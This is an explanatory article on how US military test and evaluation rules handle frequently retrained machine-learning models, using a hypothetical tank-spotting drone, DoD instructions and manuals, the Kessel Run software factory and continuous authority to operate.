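# Continuous software delivery and fixed-configuration testing of military machine learning

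## What is being tested, what is being updated, and why the two conflict

Armed forces usually test equipment in a fixed configuration, or frozen baseline, which is one exact combination of hardware, code and settings. Engineers settle on the combination, testers try it out, and officials approve it for use. This method suits a howitzer, or software that changes every few years. It is harder to apply now that military software organisations aim to release new versions weekly or even daily, and some of those releases contain machine learning models, which developers retrain when targets, sensors or the enemy's habits change.

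Most of the public rules and evidence on this subject are American and come largely from the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. "The Pentagon" below means that department.

### From images to a fielded model

Suppose an army wants a small drone to pick out tanks in its camera picture. Developers collect aerial images, and people label the tanks in them. A training program then uses these labelled images, called training data, to adjust the numbers in a model, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes rules for what a tank looks like. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward meaning that an engineer could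 inspect.

Developers keep two sets of images out of training. They use the validation data to steer the training and the test data only at the end. If the test data contain 1,000 images, 200 of them with a tank, a model might report a tank in 190 images and be right in 171. Its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is then 171/200, or 85.5%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 171/190, or 90%. If those figures are good enough, the developers convert the model to run on the drone's small onboard computer and install it as version 1. The conversion can slightly change the model's outputs. Version 1, the camera, the flight software and the ground station together make up a fixed configuration.

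Version 1 enters service in summer. By January, snow lies on the vehicles and the enemy has bolted metal cages over the turrets. The drone now misses tanks that it would have found in July, although the model's weights have not changed. This loss of performance, caused by a change in the data that a fielded model receives, is called drift. Drift can also occur when the correct label changes, for instance when the enemy starts driving captured vehicles that are labeled as friendly. The Pentagon's testers also use the word for performance losses caused by software updates.

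The remedy is to add winter images and retrain, either from scratch or by training version 1 further. The result, version 2, is a different set of weights. Training also involves chance, and the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires operational testers to allow for repeated runs on the same data producing different models. Developers therefore have to measure whether version 2 still handles the summer images as version 1 did. The share of inputs on which the two versions disagree is called churn.

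### How new versions reach the drone

In an older style of programme, developers finish the software and then hand it to security staff, testers and users in turn. DevSecOps (development, security and operations) combines these jobs in one process that releases small changes often. When a programmer submits a change, a chain of automated steps called a pipeline merges it with everyone else's code, builds the program, runs tests and security scans, and packages the program for release if it passes. Many of the tests are regression tests, which repeat earlier tests with known results to check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. A software factory is a military organisation with its own staff, tools and pipeline for this work.

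Machine-learning developers also use the word "pipeline", but for the process of specifying a model, preparing the data, training the model and assessing it. That pipeline produces the weights, and the delivery pipeline sends them to the drone. A factory can join the two pipelines so that newly labelled images go in and a new release comes out.

American procurement rules encourage this way of working. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main set of rules for buying software. The pathway relies on short cycles of building and release, and on continuous authority to operate (cATO), a standing permission that lets approved teams release changes without a new security authorization for each one. The study traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through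 the pathway's planning documents. Both fitted the general scheme of small, frequent deliveries, but the core guidance was weak or absent on matters specific to AI, such as what should trigger retraining or how to manage drift. Supplementary documents filled only some of the gaps. The study covered written guidance, so it would not show good practice that some programme offices may well have worked out for themselves.

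### Three kinds of change

An update to the drone's software can be any of three quite different things, and the word "update" hides the difference.

The simplest update is an ordinary code patch. Suppose the operator's screen draws the box around a tank slightly too far to the left, and a programmer fixes it. She can identify the lines she changed and work out which functions depend on them. The model's weights stay the same, so most of the evidence about recognition still applies. This isn't true of every patch, since a change to the code that resizes each image before it reaches the model could alter every output. The Pentagon's developmental-test office likewise treats AI that consists only of human-written rules as ordinary software, for which ordinary software tests are enough.

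With offline retraining, developers produce new weights on the ground, assess them and release them as a new version. The weights stay fixed between releases, but nobody can read the difference between one version and the next the way a programmer reads a patch, because millions of weights may have changed slightly and no single weight has a particular meaning.

The third kind is learning while in use, where the weights change on the drone itself in response to what its camera picks up. There is no release, so testers have no natural point at which to test, and after a month ten drones may be carrying ten different models. The Department of Defense guidebook covers this case briefly. Testers would have to repeat their regression tests as the system changes, and test its worst behaviour as well as its average behaviour.

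What follows deals mainly with offline retraining. A software factory can automate this kind of change, and each retraining produces a specific model that someone could, in principle, test.

### Four approvals that people confuse

If an official announces that the army has "approved" the drone's model, the word may refer to any of four decisions.

| Approval | Who gives it | Question it answers | What it covers |
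|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | A named authorizing official | Is the cybersecurity risk of running this system acceptable? | The system and its security controls |
| Developmental and operational test results | Test teams report, and acquisition officials decide | Does it meet its specification, and does it work in its mission? | The version tested, under the conditions of the test |
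| Safety or airworthiness certificate | Safety and airworthiness authorities, usually within the service | Can people operate it without unacceptable danger? | The aircraft as built and equipped, within set limits |
| Legal and policy review | Legal reviewers and, for some autonomous weapons, three senior officials | Is the weapon lawful, and do commanders keep proper judgment over force? | The weapon and its intended use |

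The security authorization, or authority to operate (ATO), falls under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). An earlier edition of the same instruction (Department of Defense, 2014) required every system to have an authorizing official, who permits it to run if the level of risk is acceptable. The official formally assumes responsibility, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2023), and reviews a plan of security controls, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*. For the drone, those controls would include encrypted radio links and limits on who can load software. Machine learning adds the question of whether anyone has tampered with the training images, an attack known as data poisoning. Someone else is responsible for checking whether the model mistakes a bus for a tank in ordinary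 use.

This is first a problem for the testers. Developmental testing takes place while the system is being built, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. The recall figure of 85.5% is a developmental result. In operational testing, independent testers have typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, to see whether a tired crew with a jammed radio link still finds the right vehicles. Under the Department of Defense manual of 2024, each service's operational test agency judges the effectiveness, suitability and survivability of the model as part of the whole system, including the crew. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the more important programmes. Test reports do not authorise the purchase or fielding of a system, but acquisition officials weigh them as evidence when making those decisions.

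How retraining affects the safety or airworthiness certificate depends largely on what the model's output controls. If the model only draws a box on a screen, a retrained version is unlikely to cause a crash. If the autopilot steers towards the box, the retrained model becomes part of the case for safe flight. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to look for hazards that arise from gaps in the training data, and for outputs that change sharply when the input barely changes.

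The fourth approval depends on how the army means to use the weapon, so drones with identical weights could fall under different rules. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive usually known as 3000.09, does not cover unarmed drones. An armed drone whose operator chooses each target is a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing and a legal review but no approval from the top of the Pentagon. A drone that selects targets and strikes them with no further human input is an autonomous weapon. Unless an exemption applies (there is one for certain supervised defences against incoming attacks), three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first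 and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

These reviews also cover more than the single version described in a test report. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the old ones, so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. A model that developers have retrained on snowy pictures of the same tanks might well remain within that approval. Version 2 could then replace version 1 without a new policy approval or, where a team holds a continuous authorization, a new security decision, even though the test report would still describe version 1.

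### The conflict

A test produces evidence about one version, but the delivery process is designed to replace that version. If the operational test of version 1 takes three months from first flight to final report, and the factory releases new weights every two weeks, the drones will be carrying version 7 by the time the report arrives.

It is hard to infer how version 7 will behave from tests of version 1. With conventional equipment, engineers routinely make this kind of inference. They fly an aircraft at several speeds and heights, then use physics to estimate its behavior between those points. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that this works badly for machine learning because no comparable theory predicts how a model will behave between tested points. A slight change in the picture can flip the output, and failures may be scattered through the ordinary range of conditions,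 while testers expect them at the edges. The flights of version 1 therefore leave much unknown even about version 1, and applying their results to version 7 requires a second inference, from one set of weights to another. The guidebook accepts that evaluation must now extend beyond both the tested conditions and the tested version.

The guidebook also says that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". The same office repeats the claim in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page which adds that formally approved policy on such testing is not yet available. The claim is right for models that learn in use, but it seems too strong for models retrained offline. Each retrained version is still fixed, though for a shorter time, and testers can store it, test it and return to it if the next version performs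 worse. But they may not have the time, flights and new images to test every version as thoroughly as the first. The guidebook predicts higher costs and longer schedules, and warns that test teams which a programme would normally run down after fielding will have to stay.

Refusing all updates would not keep the test evidence valid either. If the army keeps version 1, the configuration stays the same but snow still changes the conditions, so the recall measured in July does not predict the recall the crew gets in January. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of an AI-enabled weapon can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. It also requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after the initial operational test. A drone that can be reprogrammed more rapidly is likely to need more of this testing.

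## How a fixed configuration is tested and approved

If the army buys enough of these drones, the purchase becomes a major defence acquisition programme, and American law requires an operational test before full production. Department policy also covers smaller programmes and sets out most of the procedure. This division between law and policy matters for software because the law's conditions apply to a decision about production, and a new set of weights does not need to be manufactured.

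### What the law requires

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, requires an operational test to be a field test with typical users in realistic combat conditions. It also governs DOT&E, whose director the president appoints from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The president must give Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director and staff are independent of the officials who run acquisition, and the director can report directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. Congress limited the office's role in developmental testing to giving advice.

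Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* gives DOT&E its power over individual programmes. DOT&E must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before an operational test can start. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A simulation or a review of documents does not by itself count as an operational test. After testing, DOT&E reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that come before full output, until the defence committees of Congress have received this report. A neighbouring provision, the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs*, sets a similar condition for realistic tests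 of whether certain systems survive enemy attack.

These conditions still leave the department some discretion. DOT&E must report before the production decision, but the report does not have to be favourable. The department can also send a weapon into operational use before that decision, and DOT&E then reports as soon as practicable afterwards. Section 4171 does not require a second test when developers change the software of a weapon already in full production. DOT&E's report on the drone would cover version 1, because the crews flew that version, and the law lets the department decide what version 2 needs.

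DOT&E can oversee some programmes below the size threshold by designating them as major, which by law subjects them to the rules for major programmes on test-plan approval and reporting. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) lists a militarily significant change to an existing system as one ground for designation. In principle, DOT&E could therefore designate a cheap drone's programme if developers gave the drone a very different model, but it would first have to learn of the change.

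### From test strategy to fielding

Instruction 5000.98 took effect in December 2024 and sets the department's policy for operational tests in programmes of every size. It replaced the operational-test rules in an older instruction, 5000.89. Developmental testing seems to remain under the old rules for now. A guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) still lists 5000.89 among the relevant policies, and slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, show a new developmental-test document as still to come. According to the slides, instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The remark about fixed configurations in the Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI is therefore advice.

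Testing the drone begins with a test strategy. When the programme starts, its manager assembles a team that includes developmental and operational testers, users, intelligence staff and safety officers. They agree what to test, by what methods, when and at what cost, and what evidence each later decision will need. A decision to buy the first 200 drones might rest on recorded video, while a decision to equip every brigade might rest on trials with crews. If the programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E approves the strategy and every operational test plan, and it normally receives the final text at least 30 days before the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) now covers these strategies, which DOT&E previously handled through a guidebook and interim guidance.

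The team then has to track exactly what it is testing, which engineers call configuration control. It records the parts and software versions that make up the system and logs every change. For the initial operational test, the Department of Defense instruction requires hardware that is built with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes planned for full production and that runs the intended production software. A hand-built prototype running a laboratory model would not qualify. The rule is looser when the product is software. Testers define the product by what the developers have finished so far and their plan for later releases, so policy already allows an unfinished product to be tested.

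Developmental testers first look for faults, and the manager has to leave time to fix them and check the fixes. A readiness review then covers the results, the remaining technical risks, the safety certificates and the state of configuration control. A drone whose model crashes the onboard computer on every third flight should not pass this review.

In the operational test, trained crews use the drone with everything it depends on, against jamming and other threats they would expect in war. The testers confirm that the drone is in the required configuration. If DOT&E oversees the programme, it must agree to any change to the approved plan. If the test leader cannot reach DOT&E staff in time, the test may go ahead with the change, and the leader informs DOT&E afterwards. If data are lost or corrupted, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

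The service's test agency and DOT&E analyse the data separately, and for programmes that DOT&E oversees, each writes a report. The agency must describe the test's conditions and limitations along with its verdict, so a reader could learn, for example, that the testers did not fly the drone over snow. Acquisition officials then decide whether to buy and field the drone.

Under department policy, testing continues after that decision. Testers use follow-on operational tests to examine the effects of a modification, an observed decline in performance, or a new environment, mission or threat. The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. It also requires the programme manager to work out with the testers what should trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a substantial change in the operating environment. It doesn't set the triggers, so two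 programmes with similar models could have quite different ones.

### Why testers freeze the version

Testers use a small number of trials to predict how a system will perform in a much larger number of later missions. Suppose crews fly version 1 of the drone in 50 trials. It finds the target in 36 of 40 trials in open ground (90%) and 6 of 10 in woodland (60%), for a total of 42 of 50 (84%). Testers would like to tell the army that the drone will succeed about 84% of the time in service.

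That claim holds only if the army keeps using the same system in the same mix of conditions. If half of the real missions take place in woodland, version 1 will succeed in about 75% of all missions. Suppose developers retrain the model, and version 2 finds 95% of targets in open ground but only 50% in woodland. On the original mix of trials, version 2 would score 86% and look like an improvement. In service, it would succeed 72.5% of the time, which is worse than version 1.

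The two sources of error can be separated. Let p₁(c) and p₂(c) be the chances that version 1 and version 2 succeed in condition c. Let q(c) be the share of test trials in that condition and r(c) the share of real missions. The gap between how version 2 does in service and how version 1 did in the test is then:

Σ r(c) × [p₂(c) − p₁(c)] + Σ [r(c) − q(c)] × p₁(c)

The left-hand sum is the effect of changing the version, a loss of 2.5 percentage points. The right-hand sum is the effect of changing the conditions, a loss of 9 points. Together they account for the fall from 84% to 72.5%. Chance adds a further error, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. Freezing the version sets the left-hand sum to zero, but to reduce the right-hand sum testers depend on realistic test conditions, which the law also requires.

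Freezing the version also ensures that every trial tests the same software. If developers installed version 2 after the 25th trial, the average over all 50 trials would not measure either version's performance. If the drone then flew into a tree on trial 30, engineers would have to determine whether the new weights were to blame before they could use any results from the first 25 trials.

In practice, a programme doesn't discard its old results after every change. Under the Department of Defense instruction, testers score data from earlier events to decide whether they are good enough to use, and recheck accepted data if later hardware or software changes may have affected them. The instruction also favours Bayesian methods, in which an analyst revises an estimate based on earlier evidence as new trials come in. Testers can keep the recognition results after a patch to the operator's screen,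 but after retraining, someone has to decide how much weight to give version 1's 42 successes as evidence about version 2. They have to make that decision before the Bayesian calculation, which takes the weight as an input.

### How the rules treat ordinary software

A programme that releases software every two weeks cannot go through the whole sequence each time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) therefore spreads testing along the delivery pipeline and times it to match releases. While planning a release, the team includes operational-test aims in its definition of finished work. Programmers test each unit of code as they build it. Testers then check the assembled functions, the security of the running program and its links to other systems. Later, they check how it copes with heavy use and whether users accept it. Regression tests take place during building, before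 release to a rehearsal environment and before delivery. An initial or follow-on operational test comes before deployment to users, and operators monitor the system afterwards.

A contractor that owns and operates a software factory does much of this testing and shares the data, while in a government factory the government's own team does it. Either way, the manual requires factories to put their test results into a shared repository almost as soon as they have them, and requires programme managers to give operational testers access to the contractor's pipelines, test scripts and reports. Independent testers need this access to check the factory's results for themselves.

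The manual also lets test organisations write one plan for a type of test and reuse it in every cycle, so DOT&E can examine the method once even as the software changes. If DOT&E had to receive a new plan 30 days before testing each fortnightly release, developers would produce two more versions before the first was tested. Under the manual, reports should also be shorter, match the timing of the releases and draw on automated results.

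The head of the development team releases software to testing and production, and the programme manager deploys it to users. Neither is an independent tester, but operational testers supply evidence for both decisions. They must run an independent operational test when the data from the pipeline are not enough to judge the system, and they must check that crews can return to the previous version if an update goes wrong. The manual states that the security process, including a continuous authorization, does not replace its test procedures, so a team with permission to release daily must still provide the testers with evidence.

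The Department of Defense software manual is weakest on staffing. A programme's test strategy must include mission-based testing for each software release, but the manual requires operational testers to embed staff and tools in the development cycle only "as resources allow". The general instruction uses the same words for their work in software factories. An agency with three analysts and twenty programmes would comply while observing hardly any releases. Much of the evidence would then come from the developers, and the independent testers would only assess whether it was credible.

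Programmes on the Software Acquisition Pathway must deliver their first usable capability within a year of the Department of Defense committing money, and new capability at least once a year after that. Under the department's Instruction 5000.98, the test agency may choose a full initial operational test or a lighter operational assessment, depending on how critical a release is to the mission. But elsewhere in the instruction, the department forbids programmes on this pathway to replace the initial test with an assessment. The text could be clearer, but it probably means that at least one release must go through the full test and some others need not.

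### The manual on machine learning

The drone's model falls under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Instruction 5000.98 refers testers of AI to a Manual 5000.97, apparently this manual's earlier number. The manual adds a fourth dataset to the training, validation and test sets that developers normally keep.

| Dataset | Where it comes from | Who has it | What it is for |
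|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers, with access for testers | Setting the weights, never judging operational performance |
| Validation | The same population as the training data | Developers, with access for testers | Checking how well the model learns and adjusting the training settings |
| Test | Often the same population again | Developers and testers | Measuring the trained model on data that both sides know |
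| Independent test | Realistic scenarios, with no item from the other sets | Testers only | Judging performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions |

The fourth set is needed because a model can do well on images that resemble its training data by relying on cues that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the developers filmed tanks on three afternoons at one range and divided the frames among their own three sets. Their test set would contain new frames, but the light, the ground and the individual tanks would be the same. A model that had partly learned to recognise that range could still score 90%. The independent set might contain other terrain, smoke, decoys and damaged images, and the same model might score 70% on it. The 20-point gap would warn evaluators that the model may be less reliable in other conditions, which they could not have learned from the developers' test alone.

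Testers can interpret such a gap only if they know what the model was trained on. The manual therefore gives them access to the training data, the model's specifications and the developers' methods, although developers may not see the independent set. Suggested measures of a test's adequacy include how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the army will use the system. These measures can conflict, because a test set of only unusual images would differ greatly from the training data but might not represent ordinary flights well.

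Under the manual, the programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" who helps the test agency to identify, maintain and withhold the independent set. This weakens the safeguard, because the programme has an interest in a good result. The agency shares control of the data, so developers are not simply assessing their own work, but a separate custodian whom the agency alone appointed would be easier to trust.

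Withholding data for testing leaves developers with less to train on, and frequent retraining makes this problem worse. When the enemy begins to fit cages over turrets, the army may at first have only 500 pictures of them. If testers keep 200, the developers have 300 left to train on, and the next version may be worse as a result. If testers keep none, nobody outside the development team can tell whether the retraining worked. The manual calls for planning documents to define how the independent set will grow, but it has no rule for dividing scarce new images.

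Repeated use can also make the test set less reliable, even if no images leak. Suppose testers return a score for each of 26 versions in a year, and the developers drop every change that lowered it. The developers are then adjusting the model to the hidden images through the scores, much as they adjust it to their own validation data. Using new images slows this down, and so would telling developers less than the full score.

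Under the manual, testers must also remember that the same training data can produce different models, so approving the data and method does not establish how a particular set of weights will behave. The manual allows developers to repeat training until a model reaches the required score, which is sensible engineering but can inflate the score. If ten runs produce equally good models, their measured scores will still vary a little, and the highest will overstate how good that model is. Testers should discount the winning score until the model has been tested on images that were not used to choose it.

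The test plan must therefore state when, how and how often developers train the model, including any training during the test. It must also set out which regression tests follow each round of training, and how changes in performance relate to earlier test results. Each version of the data and the model needs a record, so that testers can trace a result to the weights that produced it. Testers must also assess the model as part of the whole system, after any compression or conversion for the onboard computer, because crews will use it in that form.

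The Department of Defense says testing "must keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and must continue once the system is in service. The manual's methods for doing this are automated testing wherever possible, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, alerts, and the ability to return to an earlier version. But it sets no minimum number of trials and no deadline, and it leaves each programme to define which events after fielding trigger further operational tests. A programme that retrains every two weeks must therefore keep up with little guidance on how to judge whether it has.

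The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where the training data carry correct answers, because testers' procedures for that kind are the most mature. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department intends to add these kinds when their procedures mature. One passage does require test plans to allow for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical output typical of generative models. A planning assistant built on a language model must still undergo operational testing under Instruction 5000.98, but its testers have no detailed procedure to follow.

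The Pentagon does not appear to have closed this gap. In July 2026, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presented the December 2024 instruction and its manuals, including the one on AI, and mentioned no revision. A month earlier, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no later change to the instruction, though it does not track the manuals. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a 2026 copy of the law, still includes the condition on full production. The developmental-test office is no further ahead, and the Department of Defense web page on the office's AI work describes the methods and tools as "still emerging".

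### Where the method breaks down

Complaints that operational testing lags behind software are much older than these manuals. About thirty years after Congress created DOT&E, Federal News Network wrote that software had become as vital to developing the F-35 fighter as thrust and fuel consumption had once been, and that DOT&E's methods for assessing such systems had not fully caught up. The 2024 documents address much of that complaint, at least in policy, by moving testers into the pipeline and letting them reuse plans and data, but they cannot shorten a field trial.

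Retraining the drone's model every two weeks produces 26 versions a year. Testers could run each one against the independent images overnight. A trial with crews, vehicles, jammers and a booked range might take three weeks, and the army might manage two a year. The other 24 versions would then reach soldiers with a score on stored images but no operational trial results of their own.

The score would miss some of what operational tests are meant to find. Suppose version 9 has the same recall and precision as version 8, but its false alarms are now on farm tractors instead of scattered among rocks and shadows. In a farming district, the crew sees several false boxes an hour and begins to ignore all boxes, including the correct ones. Neither the overnight run, which uses stored images and no crew, nor a trial of version 8 would reveal this. Testers could review version 9's errors by type and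 call for a short trial with one crew if the pattern had changed. This would be much cheaper than a full operational test and is probably the most that a two-weekly schedule allows.

The fastest acquisition pathways also lack the regular follow-on test. The exceptions listed in Instruction 5000.98 include the pathway for urgent needs, which covers equipment that can be fielded in under two years, and the middle tier, which covers rapid prototyping and fielding. An urgent programme still needs an assessment after deployment, and the Department of Defense manual on AI requires testers to evaluate the effects of model updates, whatever the pathway. But a drone that the army buys quickly for use against an enemy who changes camouflage every month is likely to need retraining more often than most equipment, and it would have no regular follow-on test of the retrained model.

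## How software factories and continuous authorization work

Developers at Kessel Run, the Air Force software factory in Boston that many later factories copied, released new code several times a day in the early 2020s, so two weeks between versions would be a long gap there. Its best-known products are planning tools for headquarters staff, but a factory that updated the drone's model would use much the same process and need the same kind of permission.

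### Kessel Run and the air operations centres

Kessel Run grew out of a failed attempt to modernise the air operations centres, the command posts where staff plan and direct a region's air missions. The Air Force set requirements for new software in 2006 and cancelled the upgrade, AOC 10.2, in 2017. In *Kessel Run*, an admiring account in a study by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, Ward (2019) put the spending at $430 million over ten years and quoted Senator John McCain's complaint that the programme had delivered no meaningful capability. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run from 2020 to 2022, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that by late 2016 the contractor was three years behind schedule and the estimated development cost had risen from $374 million to $745 million.

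In October 2016 members of the board visited the centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where airmen were planning refuelling flights with magnets and marker pens on a whiteboard. A Pentagon innovation office provided $1 million, and a small team worked beside the planners to build a replacement called Jigsaw. The planners were using it by April 2017, four months after work began. According to Beachkofski, Jigsaw cut a task that took six people eight hours to three hours. It also saved 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week and freed tanker aircraft, which together were worth $750,000 to $1 million a week.

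He added that Jigsaw had essentially paid for itself within six months, although at that rate it would have repaid $1 million in less than two weeks. The weekly figure may reflect savings after planners had learned to use the tool fully. These claims also come from the organisation that built it. Still, a tenth of the claimed saving would have covered the cost in about three months, so Jigsaw was probably a good buy.

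Kessel Run then built tools for the rest of the centre's work. In January 2021 it released the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), a set of ten applications that shared data. The suite was a minimum viable product, an early version released so that developers can learn from users what to fix. Katz and Ising (2021) reported on the factory's own website that the team knew the suite was not yet right and wanted planners to help find out why. By 2022 the centre in Qatar no longer needed its old planning system for daily operations, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software*.

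Planners can come to depend on an early version before it is ready for a crisis. In August 2021 they were using Slapshot, one of the KRADOS tools, to schedule flights out of Kabul. The developers knew that Slapshot could not handle a large surge and had put off fixing this until the following summer. The evacuation multiplied the number of missions by ten within days, and the program stopped loading.

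Staff in Qatar reported the fault at 2:49 a.m. Boston time. The developers joined the response at 7:09, and at 8:28 the applications crashed completely. By 9:07 the team had cleared a full disk and doubled the computing power. At 10:25 it added a feature to the live system to split the missions into smaller groups, and at 4:06 p.m. users confirmed that the problem was over. Few traditional programmes could write and release a feature in a morning. With a realistic operational test, though, commanders would have learned of the weakness before thousands of people were waiting at an airport.

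Three years later, nobody had yet conducted a dedicated operational test of Block 20, the group of upgrades that includes KRADOS, according to *Air Operations Center*, DOT&E's entry on the programme for fiscal year 2024. Testers had watched two usability assessments and a major exercise, but these did not yield enough data to judge whether the software was effective or suitable. They could not judge its resistance to cyber attack either. Block 20 was installed at the site of a cyber test, but operational constraints and administrators' decisions kept the testers away from it. The programme also lacked the DOT&E-approved test strategy it should have had before beginning full development under the Software Acquisition Pathway in October 2021.

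None of this shows that KRADOS works badly. The Air Force held that Block 20 should undergo an operational test once it could carry out the centre's mission across the whole range of conflict. This is somewhat reasonable, since testing an unfinished suite would mostly reveal that parts were missing. But a factory that delivers continuously may never declare its product finished, and people were already using this one to plan real missions. DOT&E asked only for frequent observation and perhaps one test a year at a centre that used the old and new systems together.

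The older system, Increment 10.1, also gets periodic releases, and it received such testing. That year the Air Force judged two of the releases operationally effective after tests under a DOT&E-approved plan. Independent testing can therefore keep up with regular releases when there are two or three a year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommended cyber assessments of software factories and their supply chains, which the office had urged the Air Force to carry out for Block 20.

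Kessel Run's early teams mixed airmen, civil servants and contractors paid by the hour. In 2025 its leader, Col. Richard Lopez, moved to a "government-led, vendor-managed" model, in which one company writes the code for each group of products and government engineers manage the work. Lopez told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'*) that officials and developers would still work together every day, and that a single supplier would be more accountable. An engineer who had worked there since 2019 objected that the Pentagon had always bought software this way, generally with poor results.

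Bryon Kroger, one of the founders, thought Lopez might have misdiagnosed the problem but agreed that companies should write the code. He said the factory was failing by 2022, partly because the Air Force lent it coders for only six months at a time. In his view, the new model needs officials who know enough about software to write good contracts. Contractors will also hold more of the test data under this model, so independent testers will depend more on their right to access contractors' pipelines.

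By August 2026, Kessel Run was a division of the Air Force's command, control and battle management portfolio (Blumenstein, *AF chief scientists track Kessel Run push to modernize DAF Battle Network*). Col. Brian Viola had taken over from Lopez in June (Blumenstein, *Delivering combat advantage*). The Air Force still posts some of its own coders there, and DVIDS's *C3BM launches software developer student pipeline* (2026) describes a new course to train them.

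The factory is also moving towards machine learning. In February it launched a programme for next-generation operations centres, with a contract planned for June 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies the factory wants for speeding up decisions. If it buys them, it will also have to deliver retrained models through a process that developers built for planning tools.

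### A code patch on its way to the drone

To make the patch that moves the box on the operator's screen, the programmer changes a few lines on her own computer and commits them, meaning she saves them, with her name and a note, in a shared repository that keeps every earlier version. The commit starts the pipeline, which builds the program and runs the automated tests. One test might place a tank at a known point in a picture and check that the box lands on it. If the box misses, the pipeline stops and she has to fix her patch.

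Security scans follow. One tool checks the source code for dangerous patterns, such as a routine that accepts a radio message without checking its length. Another attacks the program while it runs. A third lists the program's outside components in a software bill of materials and looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. A rule called a control gate then lets the patch through or blocks it, for example because a scan has found a serious vulnerability that nobody has fixed.

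The pipeline packages the program and signs it. It computes a hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from that hash. The drone's ground station recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered even one bit on the way, the check fails and the station should reject the file.

Before release, developers install the package in a staging environment, a copy of the working system, and test it with the other applications. Kessel Run then moved the same package to its users. According to Beachkofski in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the factory sent code through a deployment pipeline every 3.3 hours on average. A change took about eight hours to reach users once its developers were ready. Much of that time went to burning CDs to carry files onto classified networks and scanning them at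 both ends. For the drone, somebody would also have to load the file onto each aircraft, so different drones might carry different versions for a while.

After the release, monitoring software checks for crashes, slow responses and signs of a break-in. Kessel Run's teams resolved a typical fault in under two hours. If a release causes trouble, the team can roll it back by reinstalling the earlier package. A rollback is usually quick, but it is harder if the new version has changed the format of stored data or the drones are out of contact.

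### The standing security permission

An eight-hour pipeline is of little use if each release then waits months for a security decision. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that many defence agencies regarded obtaining an authority to operate as the longest step in developing and deploying software. Kessel Run avoided this delay with a continuous authorization, which Rise8's *The Evolution of Continuous Authority to Operate* describes as the first. Lauren Knausenberger, then an Air Force authorizing official, approved it in an April 2018 memorandum. The first two applications ran on a classified network, and the factory could produce a complete, current set of security documents for every release.

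Rise8 is Kroger's company and works in this field, so it has an interest in presenting Kessel Run's original method as the rigorous one. It complains that other organisations later won the same freedom through political favour, without doing the security work. MeriTalk reported a milder criticism from David McKeown, the Pentagon's senior information security officer, who told reporters that the services had caused confusion by using the term in different ways.

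McKeown signed a common standard for the whole department in February 2022. The Pentagon's chief information officer, or DoD CIO, issued it as a memorandum, and DoD CIO's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* sets three conditions:

- **Continuous monitoring.** The team feeds the state of all its security controls into a dashboard for the authorizing official, as close to real time as is feasible. For the drone, the dashboard might show that two ground stations lack the latest security patch.
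- **Active cyber defence.** The team must be able to counter an attack in real time or nearly so. Scanning for weaknesses and patching them does not meet this condition.
- **An approved DevSecOps design.** The factory builds its software on a platform that follows one of the department's reference designs, to guard against mistakes, unintended code and tampering by suppliers.

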